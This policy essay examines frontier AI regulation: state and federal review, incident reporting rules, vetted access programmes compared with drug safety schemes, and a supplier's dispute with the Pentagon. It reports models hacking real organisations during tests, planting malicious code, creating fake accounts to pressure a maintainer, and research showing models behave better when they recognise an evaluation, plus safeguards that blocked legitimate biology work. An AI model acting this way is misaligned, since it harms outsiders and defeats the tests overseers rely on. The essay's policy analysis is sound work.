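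SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These risks can arise before a model is released or has any customers.

### Federal review without a statute

President Trump signed an executive order on AI in June 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) gives its aims as advancing innovation, strengthening cybersecurity and protecting critical infrastructure. The order provided for reviews of frontier models before release, in which developers could choose to take part. In August the administration drew up a framework for the reviews but did not publish it.

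The word "voluntary" seems to have meant little in practice. Americans for Responsible Innovation reported in August that the administration was regularly preventing releases. A new bill would require a licence for each advanced model, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes as "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach".

By Carpenter's definition, this is a veto without the rest of approval regulation. A developer can't design a trial to meet a standard it can't read, and a court would struggle to tell whether officials refused a model for a good reason or because they disliked the company. Secrecy may be justified for some details of a test for weapons knowledge, but it is harder to justify for basic information, such as which dangers the reviewers look for and how a company can appeal.

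The administration has also relied on promises. In September, six companies signed an accord with the White House, which launched a task force called the Super Intelligence Force in early October. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the task force has since agreed on with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By the end of January, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

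These commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline. An auditor whom the company chooses and pays also has a reason to avoid upsetting it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, by a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, argues that self-regulation can be effective if the government and others take part. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups rejected voluntary commitments as insufficient and asked for compulsory, independent audits. They also asked for more examination of models, both before companies use them internally and before release.

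#### The Senate draft and the bills that followed

In September 2026, three senators were negotiating a bill that would give the government's veto a legal basis. They were John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, the leading Democrat in the talks. Rozen (2026) reported for Reuters, in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, that the bill would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain models that it considered unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on some of these risks.

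A second report, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026), added that the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps, and could send government auditors to test its products. Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable". The law's strictness would probably depend on the meaning of that word, just as the strictness of the EU's ban on AI-made intimate images may depend on the meaning of "adequate".

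*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that negotiators also disagreed about who should run the tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted scientists at the national laboratories to test whether models could help with sophisticated cyberattacks or with biological or nuclear weapons. The laboratories already employ nuclear weapons experts, whose knowledge a commercial auditor would find hard to match.

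The talks had stalled by the end of the month. Cruz told Semafor that there was no bipartisan agreement and that his committee could not take up the bill before the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Trump had already suggested that he wouldn't sign new rules for AI because he considered existing powers adequate.

By early December, Congress had three other proposals to consider. As Hashim and colleagues describe them, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models:

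- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before each release. Independent organisations would do the testing.
- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would also use independent organisations but would set no binding federal safety standards.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal or external use. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models took against outsiders.

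None of the three would override stronger state laws. This is a considerable change from June, when a bipartisan House draft included a three-year ban on state rules for developing models, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three. It would let the regulator limit how fast a company's models gained new capabilities and require a certain amount of human oversight of the company's research. It is also the only one with sponsors from both parties. But apart from emergency orders to stop a model, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, by which time developers may have replaced their current models several times. No federal statute yet gives the government a general power to block a model's release.

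### When models attacked outsiders during tests

In 2026, several companies' models broke into real organisations' computer systems while their developers were still testing them. Rozen reported that such incidents had increased the pressure on Congress. These incidents are the best evidence yet that a government may need to act before a model is deployed.

OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed four other incidents between 30 July and 9 September. Anthropic had told its Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, put a malicious package in a public software repository.

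Meta and Google had similar accidents. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) describes Meta's, and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) describes Google's. Meta and Google both confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems.

Anthropic attributed the incidents only partly to the faulty connection. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done in those four cases.

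In July, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had given the model internet access and switched off its cybersecurity safeguards. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the institute says that no harm resulted. Anthropic called its model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

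The institute then replayed the scenario to learn why the model had attacked. The model attacked just as often when told that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. When asked separately, it often answered that such an attack would be harmful. A belief that nothing in the scenario was real can therefore explain only part of the behaviour.

#### What kind of rule would have helped

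A law requiring approval before release would not have protected the victims of these incidents, because the attacks happened during the kind of testing that such a law would require. The EU's rules on high-risk uses would not have helped either. Rules about how companies run their tests, including who checks that a test computer is disconnected and who can stop the model, are the most likely to have prevented the attacks.

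Advocates of regulating uses could reply that a test is a use. The developer chooses the purpose, controls the setting and can write a justification, as the hospital must for its dosing assistant. For a test of hacking skills, the justification would describe how the testers would isolate the model, who would monitor it and what would make them stop. This is a good reply, and it would apply to government testers too. A developer is also far better able than a clinic to meet this duty.

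There is still a case for rules about models. Better isolation would have protected the outsiders in July, but Anthropic found recklessness in the model itself, and a customer could encounter it later in an ordinary task. The institute's replays are useful because they tested the model's behaviour separately from the mistake that had exposed it to the internet. A regulator with the power to stop a release could have insisted on seeing such results first.

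SB 53's duty to assess internal risks applies to this situation, although an ordinary break-in falls far below the law's thresholds of 50 injuries or $1 billion in damage. The SAFE draft would go further. Its liability rules could compensate the victims, and its evaluators would examine a model before the company used it internally, though someone would still have to run the first test.

### What tests of a model miss

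If governments are going to block models based on tests, it matters how often the tests are wrong. New tools and further training can change a model after the test, as noted under premise 2, and the model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

Tools can greatly improve a model's performance. In *SWE-agent* (2024), Yang and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to fix real bugs in published software. With only a search tool to retrieve relevant files, it fixed 1.3% of them. With an interface for opening files, editing them and running the program, it fixed 12.5%, although its parameters were the same. A regulator that tested the model without the interface would have underestimated its success rate nearly tenfold, and could not have tested it with the interface before someone wrote one.

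Further training can undo the safety measures that a regulator examined. Qi and colleagues, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), undid much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training with ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. Training on harmless data also weakened it, but to a lesser extent. Developers have since added checks to the training services they sell. They cannot impose such checks on someone who has downloaded a model, so a test of a downloadable model should include a serious attempt to remove its safeguards.

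A new setting can matter even if the model stays the same. The companies in the 2026 incidents meant to test their models in closed simulations, but one configuration mistake gave the models access to real systems. As a result, the models' developers learned something that the intended tests might never have shown.

#### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a drug in a trial, a model might behave better because it is being tested. For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and records of conversations and asked models which came from tests and which from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a group of people scored 0.92. The models on sale in late 2026 are much more capable and may well be better at this too.

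A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Schoen and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, trained OpenAI's o3 not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information, and the rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test. The researchers altered this part of its reasoning and found that the model took fewer covert actions when it thought someone was evaluating it. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

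Suppose that a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks but in only 0.1% of the tasks that it takes for tests, and that it recognises nine tests out of ten. A regulator would measure a rate of

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 1% = 0.19%

and would underestimate the real rate about fivefold. More tests of the same kind would not help, because they would measure 0.19% more precisely.

The UK AI Security Institute ran into this difficulty when it repeated its July scenario with newer Claude models. They attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested. The attack rate alone doesn't show whether Anthropic made the models safer or the models became better at recognizing the institute's scenario. Testers can try to make scenarios more realistic, for instance by building them from records of real work. They can also compare the results with the model's behavior in real use, but only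 the developer has most of the records of that use, and none exist for a model that nobody has used yet.

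## Reporting incidents caused by AI

Tests before release cannot show which uses of a model will hurt people. A government that regulates uses therefore needs reports of harm, and several laws now require AI companies to submit them. But these laws don't cover many ordinary errors, such as a wrong drug dose, and most of the requirements are too new to know how well companies comply.

### What companies must report

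Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report serious incidents to the authorities in the country where they happen. An incident is serious if the system directly or indirectly leads to one of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights
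- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider normally has 15 days to report an incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*. The deadline is 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days if the incident disrupts infrastructure or breaks the law across several countries.

Article 73 formally began to apply on 2 August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council postponed the rules for those systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so Article 73 seems to have no practical effect until then.

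The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets indirect harm broadly, including, for example, harm to a patient whose doctor makes a wrong diagnosis because software misread a scan. But the draft excludes harm from unexpected uses and from users' own unexpected errors. This is fair to providers, who can't plan for everything, but regulators know least about unexpected uses and would learn most from reports about them.

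Most harm to patients will not be reported under Article 73 of the AI Act. If an AI system is a medical device, its provider reports injuries under device law and reports only breaches of fundamental rights under the Act. Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that this avoids duplicate reports.

Developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that developers who sign the code must also track and document relevant information throughout a model's life. Their reports should identify the model, the victims and the chain of events, and include any related near misses the developer has noticed.

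The American state laws use the term "critical safety incident". In Illinois this includes harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model that injures or kills someone, some thefts of a model's parameters, and deception by a model that materially increases catastrophic risk, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. California's categories are much the same. Developers in California have 15 days to report an incident. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the limit in Illinois and New York as 72 hours, and adds that Illinois developers must alert the police or another safety authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

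| Law | Who reports to whom | Must the report name the use, the deployer and the model version? | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system to a national authority, or in some cases to the AI Office | The article doesn't list the contents, but the Commission has drafted a form | No |
| EU, models with systemic risk | Developer to the AI Office | The model, but not expressly the version, use or deployer | No |
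| California, since January 2026 | Frontier developer to the Office of Emergency Services | No, only whether the incident involved the developer's internal use | Only anonymised yearly summaries |
| New York, from January 2027 | Frontier developer to the state | No | Not routinely |
| Illinois, from January 2027 | Frontier developer to the emergency management agency and attorney general | No | Yearly agency reports, with some information exempt from disclosure |

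Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* points out that the Illinois agency must also accept reports from the public. A report in Illinois must include a date, a short plain description and the reasons the incident qualifies. A developer could mention the use and the deployer in the description but doesn't have to, so officials may struggle to sort reports by use.

### The same wrong dose in four clinics

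An invented example shows what these laws would miss. People with rheumatoid arthritis take the drug methotrexate once a week, and taking it every day can kill them. Suppose a developer releases a new version of its model that occasionally produces advice to take methotrexate daily. Four clinics, in California, New York, Illinois and Germany, offer patients chatbots from four different suppliers, all using the new version. Two patients at each clinic follow the advice and become seriously ill, and one of the German patients dies.

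The three state laws would not require a report even if a model's bad advice about methotrexate caused 80 deaths. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois's definition of catastrophic risk as virtually identical to those in California and New York. The definition covers only listed causes, such as help with a weapon or an unsupervised cyberattack, and bad advice is not one of them. Bad advice is also not what people ordinarily mean by losing control of a model.

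Under American device law, the FDA might learn of some of the cases. A chatbot sold to tell patients what dose to take is a medical device, so its supplier would have to report any serious injury it knew about. But if the clinics were ordinary doctors' offices, they would not have to tell the supplier about injuries. If the patients had instead asked a general-purpose assistant at home, probably nobody would have had to report anything.

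In Germany, the supplier would have to report the death to the device regulator within ten days of learning about it. Article 73 would add no further reporting duty, even after 2028, because the chatbot is a medical device and the harm is an injury.

Only the EU's rules on models with systemic risk require the developer of the shared model to report incidents. On a plain reading, a death that the model helped cause is a serious incident, and the developer must report it to the AI Office. The developer would first have to hear about the death, probably from the German supplier. Under the code of practice, developers should tell suppliers and users how to report incidents to them, but the code can't oblige a clinic to report one.

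#### Who could see the common cause

Each clinic and each supplier would know of at most two cases. Evans and his co-authors required at least three reports for a signal, so a regulator that sorted the reports by product would find no signal. If it sorted them by language model, it would find eight reports for the same model. But the FDA's standard form has fields for the brand, the manufacturer and the product's own model number, none of which identifies the language model inside the product.

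The developer knows which products switched to the new version, and when, but not what happened to the patients. A regulator could match harm to patients with changes of version if every report had to name the underlying model and its version. If the errors at each clinic began just after its chatbot switched, that would be strong evidence of a shared fault. The requirement would be a very small burden on suppliers, provided that developers told them whenever they updated a model without renaming it.

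Even this would not help if nobody sent the reports. At the 6% reporting rate typical for drug reactions, eight cases would produce an average of 8 × 0.06 = 0.48 reports, so the regulator would probably receive none.

The developer should also keep a copy of the faulty version. Article 73 forbids a provider investigating an incident from altering the system in ways that could hide the cause before informing the authorities. Keeping a copy need not delay a repair, because the developer can stop serving the faulty version to patients without deleting it.

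### The first official reports

No regulator appears to have published a count of the AI incident reports it has received under these laws. California's first yearly summary is not due until 2027. In November 2026, the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, which suggests that formal reports had not given it complete information.

What is publicly known about reports to the AI Office mostly concerns OpenAI, and it shows how uncertain the threshold is:

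- OpenAI told the AI Office about its models' July break-in at Hugging Face. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.
- OpenAI did not file a formal report on a security incident known as RubyGems, a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026). The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company.
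- OpenAI did file a report after its agents took over a dormant German wiki. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that nobody died, no infrastructure failed and no serious damage to property was obvious.

The Commission has not said when it received the wiki report or which provision OpenAI filed it under, so outsiders cannot tell whether the report was on time, or even required. Hennis, who writes for a company that sells AI compliance training, thinks it helped that the code of practice does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. Hennis may be right, but OpenAI was already under public pressure over its disclosures.

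All three incidents involved AI agents or computer security and attracted news coverage. They provide little evidence of whether developers would report a less conspicuous harm, such as a series of wrong doses. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how California should carry out its law, concludes that the state still needs to ensure that government receives enough information about serious incidents.

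### What the voluntary databases collect

Most public knowledge of AI incidents comes from two databases that rely heavily on news reports. Anyone can submit incidents to the AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in 2020, and its editors group articles about the same event. Each entry names the alleged developer, the deployer and those harmed, which is more than the state laws require. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* used the database to count 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than in 2023.

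The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses software to search the world's news and group articles about the same event. It covers incidents, in which AI has done harm, and hazards, in which it could have. This helps to spot new kinds of misuse early. In February 2025 the OECD proposed a common format for reports, with 29 items, seven of them compulsory, so that different countries' records could be compared.

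Neither database can show how often AI does harm. Journalists write about deepfaked politicians and chatbots that encourage suicide, but rarely about a patient who took too much methotrexate, especially if the clinic never realised that software had suggested the dose. The 56% rise could reflect more harm, more use of AI or more interest from journalists. News articles also seldom include the model's version, so even if a local newspaper had covered every case, someone studying the four clinics would probably not find the common cause in the articles.

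### Reports on AI medical devices

The FDA's device database is a better guide to how compulsory reporting might work for AI, since manufacturers have had to report serious injuries for decades. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen, Stern and colleagues, 2025) examined reports on AI devices from 2010 to 2023. It found 943 reports for a group of 823 devices, but fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports, leaving fewer than 19 reports for the more than 800 others.

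The other devices may have been safe, since many of them help radiologists who also look at the scans. But if software misses a tumour and the radiologist agrees with it, the patient's later diagnosis looks like bad luck rather than a software error. The database's categories of death, injury and malfunction also suit equipment that breaks better than software that runs without faults but is less accurate for one group of patients.

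The reports often don't show whether AI was involved. Handley, Krevat, Fong and Ratwani (2024), in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, read 429 reports on devices that use AI. They judged that AI might have contributed in 108 of them (25%). Another 148 (34%) contained too little information to tell. A regulator who counted every report on an AI device would therefore include many faults that had nothing to do with AI.

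*More than algorithms* (Lyell, Wang, Coiera and Magrabi, 2023) analysed 266 safety events involving devices with machine learning. Only 7% came from the way people used the device, but these were about four times as likely to harm someone as problems with the device itself. The numbers are small, and people may report misuse only when it has hurt someone. Still, a reporting form that covered only the software would miss some of the most harmful events.

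### Proposals for a national system

In November 2023, the National AI Advisory Committee, a group of outside experts that advised the US government, recommended an adverse-event reporting system for AI. It wanted the government to learn about emerging risks from AI already in use, as it does with medicines. Other researchers have since made more specific proposals, which differ mainly in who would submit reports and what would happen to them.

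*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Lee Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposes combining compulsory reports from certain organisations with voluntary reports and reports from the public. In the methotrexate example, a patient's daughter could then report the advice even if the clinic did not. Someone would have to read the reports from the public, many of which would be mistaken or incomplete.

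*AI incident reporting* (Shaffer Shane, 2024) suggests that Britain build on its existing regulators and have a central government team collect the incidents that none of them covers. This suits general-purpose models, whose errors appear in many sectors. The medical regulator would keep the cases in which a model confused weekly and daily doses of methotrexate, because it has the expertise to handle them. The central team could notice if the same model had made the same mistake with weekly and daily figures in payroll software.

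*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) focuses on reporting flaws rather than injuries. It proposes protecting outside researchers who test models in good faith, and creating a centre to send each flaw report to every company that might be affected. This could help before anyone is hurt, and sharing reports is useful because models from different developers often have the same flaw. But it depends on a researcher happening to test the relevant subject, such as methotrexate.

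The cheapest useful system for reporting incidents caused by AI would probably leave reports with the agencies that already receive them and add a shared record that officials could search by model, version and use.

#### Liability and trade secrets

Companies fear that a report will help someone sue them. Under both American device rules and the EU's code, a report is not an admission of fault, but a lawyer can still use it to find out what happened. Congress gave air-crash investigations more protection by barring people who sue for damages from using the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions as evidence, although they can use the facts its investigators collected. A similar rule for AI would let companies be more candid about causes without depriving injured patients of the facts. Complete immunity would go too far, because patients might then be unable to recover their losses.

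Trade secrets are a reasonable concern for a supplier's instructions to the model or a developer's analysis of its training. They are a much weaker concern for the model's name and version, what it was used for and the type of harm, which reveal little to a competitor. If regulators kept these basic facts secret too, they would repeat the FDA's mistake with surgical staplers. They could instead publish them and keep the rest confidential.

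#### Missing usage figures

Regulators would need usage figures to interpret incident reports, as they do for reports of drug side effects. Developers have logs, but contracts with business customers may forbid them to read the conversations. In that case the suppliers would have to count requests on a given topic, such as methotrexate.

With those counts, even a reporting system that misses most cases could be useful. Suppose the old version answered 300,000 questions about methotrexate and led to three reports of overdoses, while the new version has answered 20,000 and led to eight. The rates are 1 and 40 reports per 100,000 questions. If people report the same fraction of overdoses for both versions, the new version is about 40 times as dangerous, however small that fraction is. The comparison would mislead if a newspaper story had prompted more people to report overdoses after the switch,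 so investigators would still have to check the cases, but they would know which version to withdraw in the meantime.

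## Access to risky capabilities for vetted users and stated purposes

Incident reports come too late when the harm is a new pathogen or an attack on a power grid. For risks like these, AI companies have begun asking some customers to identify themselves and explain how they plan to use a model before giving them access to all its capabilities. This is the closest current practice to making people justify their use of a general-purpose model, although the companies write the rules and judge the answers themselves.

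Anthropic offers two versions of the same model at the same price. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, while Claude Mythos 5.2 has fewer safeguards and is available to approved applicants. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3% on a test of scientific research, a gap the company attributes to Fable's safeguards. Most scientists would hardly notice the difference, though it might be noticeable to those who work in virology.

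Safeguards also block harmless work. In August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks on Fable 5, an earlier version, by about 85% because too many legitimate questions were triggering them. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that the company still barred work such as virology and toxicology. For cybersecurity, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* calls making safeguards both strong and precise "a major challenge", because defenders and attackers need the same skills. Knowing who is asking can help distinguish defenders from attackers.

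### What applicants must show

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers, with stricter requirements for more dangerous work.

| Tier | Work covered | Who may apply | What they must show | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Confirming flaws, analysing malware, responding to attacks | Organisations and individuals | Identity and a description of the work | Two days |
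| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks that test a system's defences | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Also professional credentials and tighter security, including background checks | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | The same for critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Also authority to test such systems, and what the tier below prevents them from doing | None |

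An individual needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as a public register of accredited testers, and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. A company's own testing team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

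Approval normally covers only the applicant's own code and systems. A security firm needs separate permission for each service it offers to clients. Those clients may receive a finished report but may not query the model themselves.

OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak. Its Blue tier reduces refusals on several general models for defensive work, and adults with a paid plan can apply if they verify their identity and use a physical security key. The Red tier, for organisations, adds specialised cybersecurity models, one of which, GPT-6 Cyber, needs further approval. A contract alone does not give a customer access. In biology, OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. The institution must also report suspected misuse within 24 hours and name someone to watch for threats from its own staff.

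In these applications, users describe their purpose and safeguards but have to give little evidence that the model does the job better than the alternatives. Specialized Access comes closest to requiring such evidence, since applicants must explain why the tier below isn't enough.

### Monitoring, withdrawal and what the companies keep private

Anthropic stores Mythos conversations for 30 days by default to look for misuse, and its staff can review requests that its software flags. Some organisations are exempt from this storage. The company is developing a way to run the checks on data that stays in the customer's infrastructure.

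Both companies can withdraw access "in [their] sole discretion", although Anthropic ties this to activity that violates its policies. Under OpenAI's contract for cybersecurity users, false information on the application is a serious breach, and the company may suspend a customer without a refund. A customer that breaks the terms must also cover claims from third parties. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days. Neither company's programme documents mention an appeal to anyone outside the company.

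An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists several reasons for refusing an organisation, including the risk that someone could force the organisation to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. It reviews every application for Specialized Access "in collaboration with the US government", but doesn't say what officials check or whether they can veto an application. The government can also restrict access more directly, as it did earlier in 2026, when export controls made Mythos 5 unavailable until officials approved its return to a set of American organisations.

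The programme documents do not report how many people have applied, how many the companies refused, or how many lost access for misuse. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether vetting stops attackers or mostly inconveniences honest researchers. OpenAI tells applicants that it does not expect the checks to prevent all misuse.

Vetting customers also does not stop a model from behaving badly when an honest customer uses it. The testers whose models attacked outside organisations in 2026 would have passed any identity check. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* quotes OpenAI as saying that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks, "whether from misuse or misalignment".

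### Isotretinoin and the limits of a checklist

American drug law has a much older form of restricted access. Since 2007 the FDA has been able to require a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy, or REMS, when a drug's benefits would not otherwise outweigh its risks. The manufacturer runs the programme, but the FDA approves its rules. Under the strictest programmes, patients can get a drug only after the doctor, pharmacist or patient has met certain conditions. By law, these conditions must not unduly burden patients, and the manufacturer must regularly assess whether the programme works.

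Isotretinoin, first sold as Accutane, clears severe acne when other treatments have failed. It can also cause grave malformations of the brain, heart and face if someone takes it while pregnant. In 2006 its makers started a programme called iPLEDGE, which later became a REMS. For most of its history, a patient who could become pregnant went through these steps:

1. A registered doctor explained the risks, enrolled the patient and obtained written consent.
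2. The patient took a pregnancy test and then used two forms of contraception for a month, unless she committed to abstinence.
3. She took a second test. The doctor entered the result in a central system, and she answered questions there about the risks.
4. A registered pharmacist asked the system for authorisation and supplied no more than 30 days' worth of the drug. She had seven days from the test to collect it.
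5. She repeated the test, the questions and the collection every month, and continued using contraception for a month after her last dose.

In 2023 the FDA told the makers to relax some of these requirements, for instance by allowing pregnancy tests at home and ending a 19-day wait for patients who missed their first collection date.

Pregnancies continued despite these checks. Shin and colleagues (2011) studied Kaiser patients in Southern California and found 2.67 pregnancies exposed to the drug per 1,000 courses of treatment under iPLEDGE. The rate under the previous, less centralised programme was 3.11, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Tkachenko and colleagues (2019) counted 6,740 pregnancies in reports to the FDA from 1997 to 2017. The annual number peaked at 768 in 2006 and was between 218 and 310 after 2011. Some of the peak may reflect better reporting, since iPLEDGE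 itself collected pregnancy reports.

Canada relied on doctors and patients to follow similar advice, without a central system that could block the prescription. Henry and colleagues (2016) found between 186 and 367 pregnancies during 102,308 courses of treatment there, or 1.8 to 3.6 per 1,000, depending on how strictly they defined a pregnancy. The Kaiser figure falls within that range. iPLEDGE's extra steps produced no obvious advantage, but the patients and methods differed, so the comparison doesn't rule out a benefit.

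A likely reason is that the system could check a test result but not whether a couple used contraception. Similarly, an AI company can check a passport but not what someone does with an answer after copying it elsewhere. Unlike the pharmacist, though, the company can watch each request as the customer makes it and stop a suspicious series partway through.

### Why the clozapine programme ended

Clozapine is often the best drug for people with schizophrenia whom other drugs have not helped, and the FDA has also approved it for reducing suicidal behaviour. It can cause severe neutropenia, a dangerous shortage of the white blood cells that fight infection. Patients therefore had blood tests weekly for six months, fortnightly for the next six, and monthly after that. Under the drug's Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS), doctors had to submit the results, and pharmacists had to check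 that the patient was authorised to receive the drug.

Myles and colleagues (2018) combined earlier studies and estimated that about 0.9% of patients taking clozapine developed severe neutropenia and 0.013% died of it. Most cases came early in treatment. But a patient who couldn't get clozapine might relapse or die by suicide. Many psychiatrists avoided prescribing the drug, partly because of the paperwork, and a troubled move to a new computer system in 2021 left some patients at risk of losing their supply.

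In November 2024, 14 of 15 outside advisers told the FDA that the reporting requirement was unnecessary. In February 2025 the agency stopped expecting doctors and pharmacists to take part in the programme, which it formally removed that June. The agency concluded that the danger remained but doctors could now manage it without a central check, and that ending the programme would improve access. It still recommends the blood tests.

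The clozapine decision is a good precedent for reviewing vetted access regularly. It depended on evidence about both the injuries the drug caused and the harm of keeping people away from it. Anthropic has loosened its biology safeguards in a similar way, but outsiders don't have the data to judge whether it loosened them too much or too little.

### Who decides which uses a supplier may refuse

Vetting applies to a few capabilities, but AI companies' usage policies apply much more widely. These policies are private rules that customers accept by contract. In 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department raised the question of whether a supplier can hold a government to such rules.

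Anthropic refused to lift its bans on the military using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, according to The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*. The administration wanted to use AI for "all lawful purposes", CBS News' *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"* reports.

On 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. They also banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the first measures.

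Anthropic sued, calling the measures an "unlawful campaign of retaliation". Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked them in March and ruled for the company on most of its claims on 27 August. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) described the government's record justifying its actions as "slim". She found that officials had no articulable basis for believing Anthropic would sabotage its model and had punished the company for criticising the government. The Daily Journal reports that she ruled this punishment violated the First Amendment, and that officials also violated the Fifth by giving the company no proper chance to respond.

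The judge did not decide whether Anthropic's two limits were wise. According to Fortune (2026), she said in March that her ruling was not about that policy debate, and that the department "could just stop using Claude" if it was worried about its chain of command. MeriTalk reports that the August ruling also left the department free to change suppliers lawfully. The government was expected to fight the ruling, and a separate, narrower case was still pending in a Washington appeals court at the end of August.

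The government's best argument is that voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. It can also argue that a commander should not discover during an operation that a supplier objects to the mission. But a lawful use can still be a bad one if the model isn't reliable enough, and the supplier may know more about the model's reliability than the customer does. Also, if a department may use a model for anything it considers lawful, it is judging its own conduct.

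It would be better for Congress to set limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, because a statute would bind every supplier and agency. One company's refusal applies only to its own customers, and a rival can undo its effect by accepting the work. Until Congress acts, though, a supplier's right to refuse is a useful check, and it would mean little if the government could ruin a company for exercising it.

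### Objections to vetting by companies

#### Companies judge their own customers

A developer earns money from each customer it approves, so it may be tempted to approve too many. It could also turn away a competitor or a critic and call the decision a safety precaution. But developers hold the logs, understand the models and would suffer if a customer caused a disaster. Officials might do no better, and the Pentagon dispute is a reason not to give them unchecked power over access.

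A possible compromise, based on the REMS model, is for the developer to run the programme, a regulator to approve the criteria, and an independent body to hear appeals. The regulator would not have to read every application. The developer would also publish how many applicants it refused and why, without revealing details that would help an attacker.

#### Small researchers are shut out

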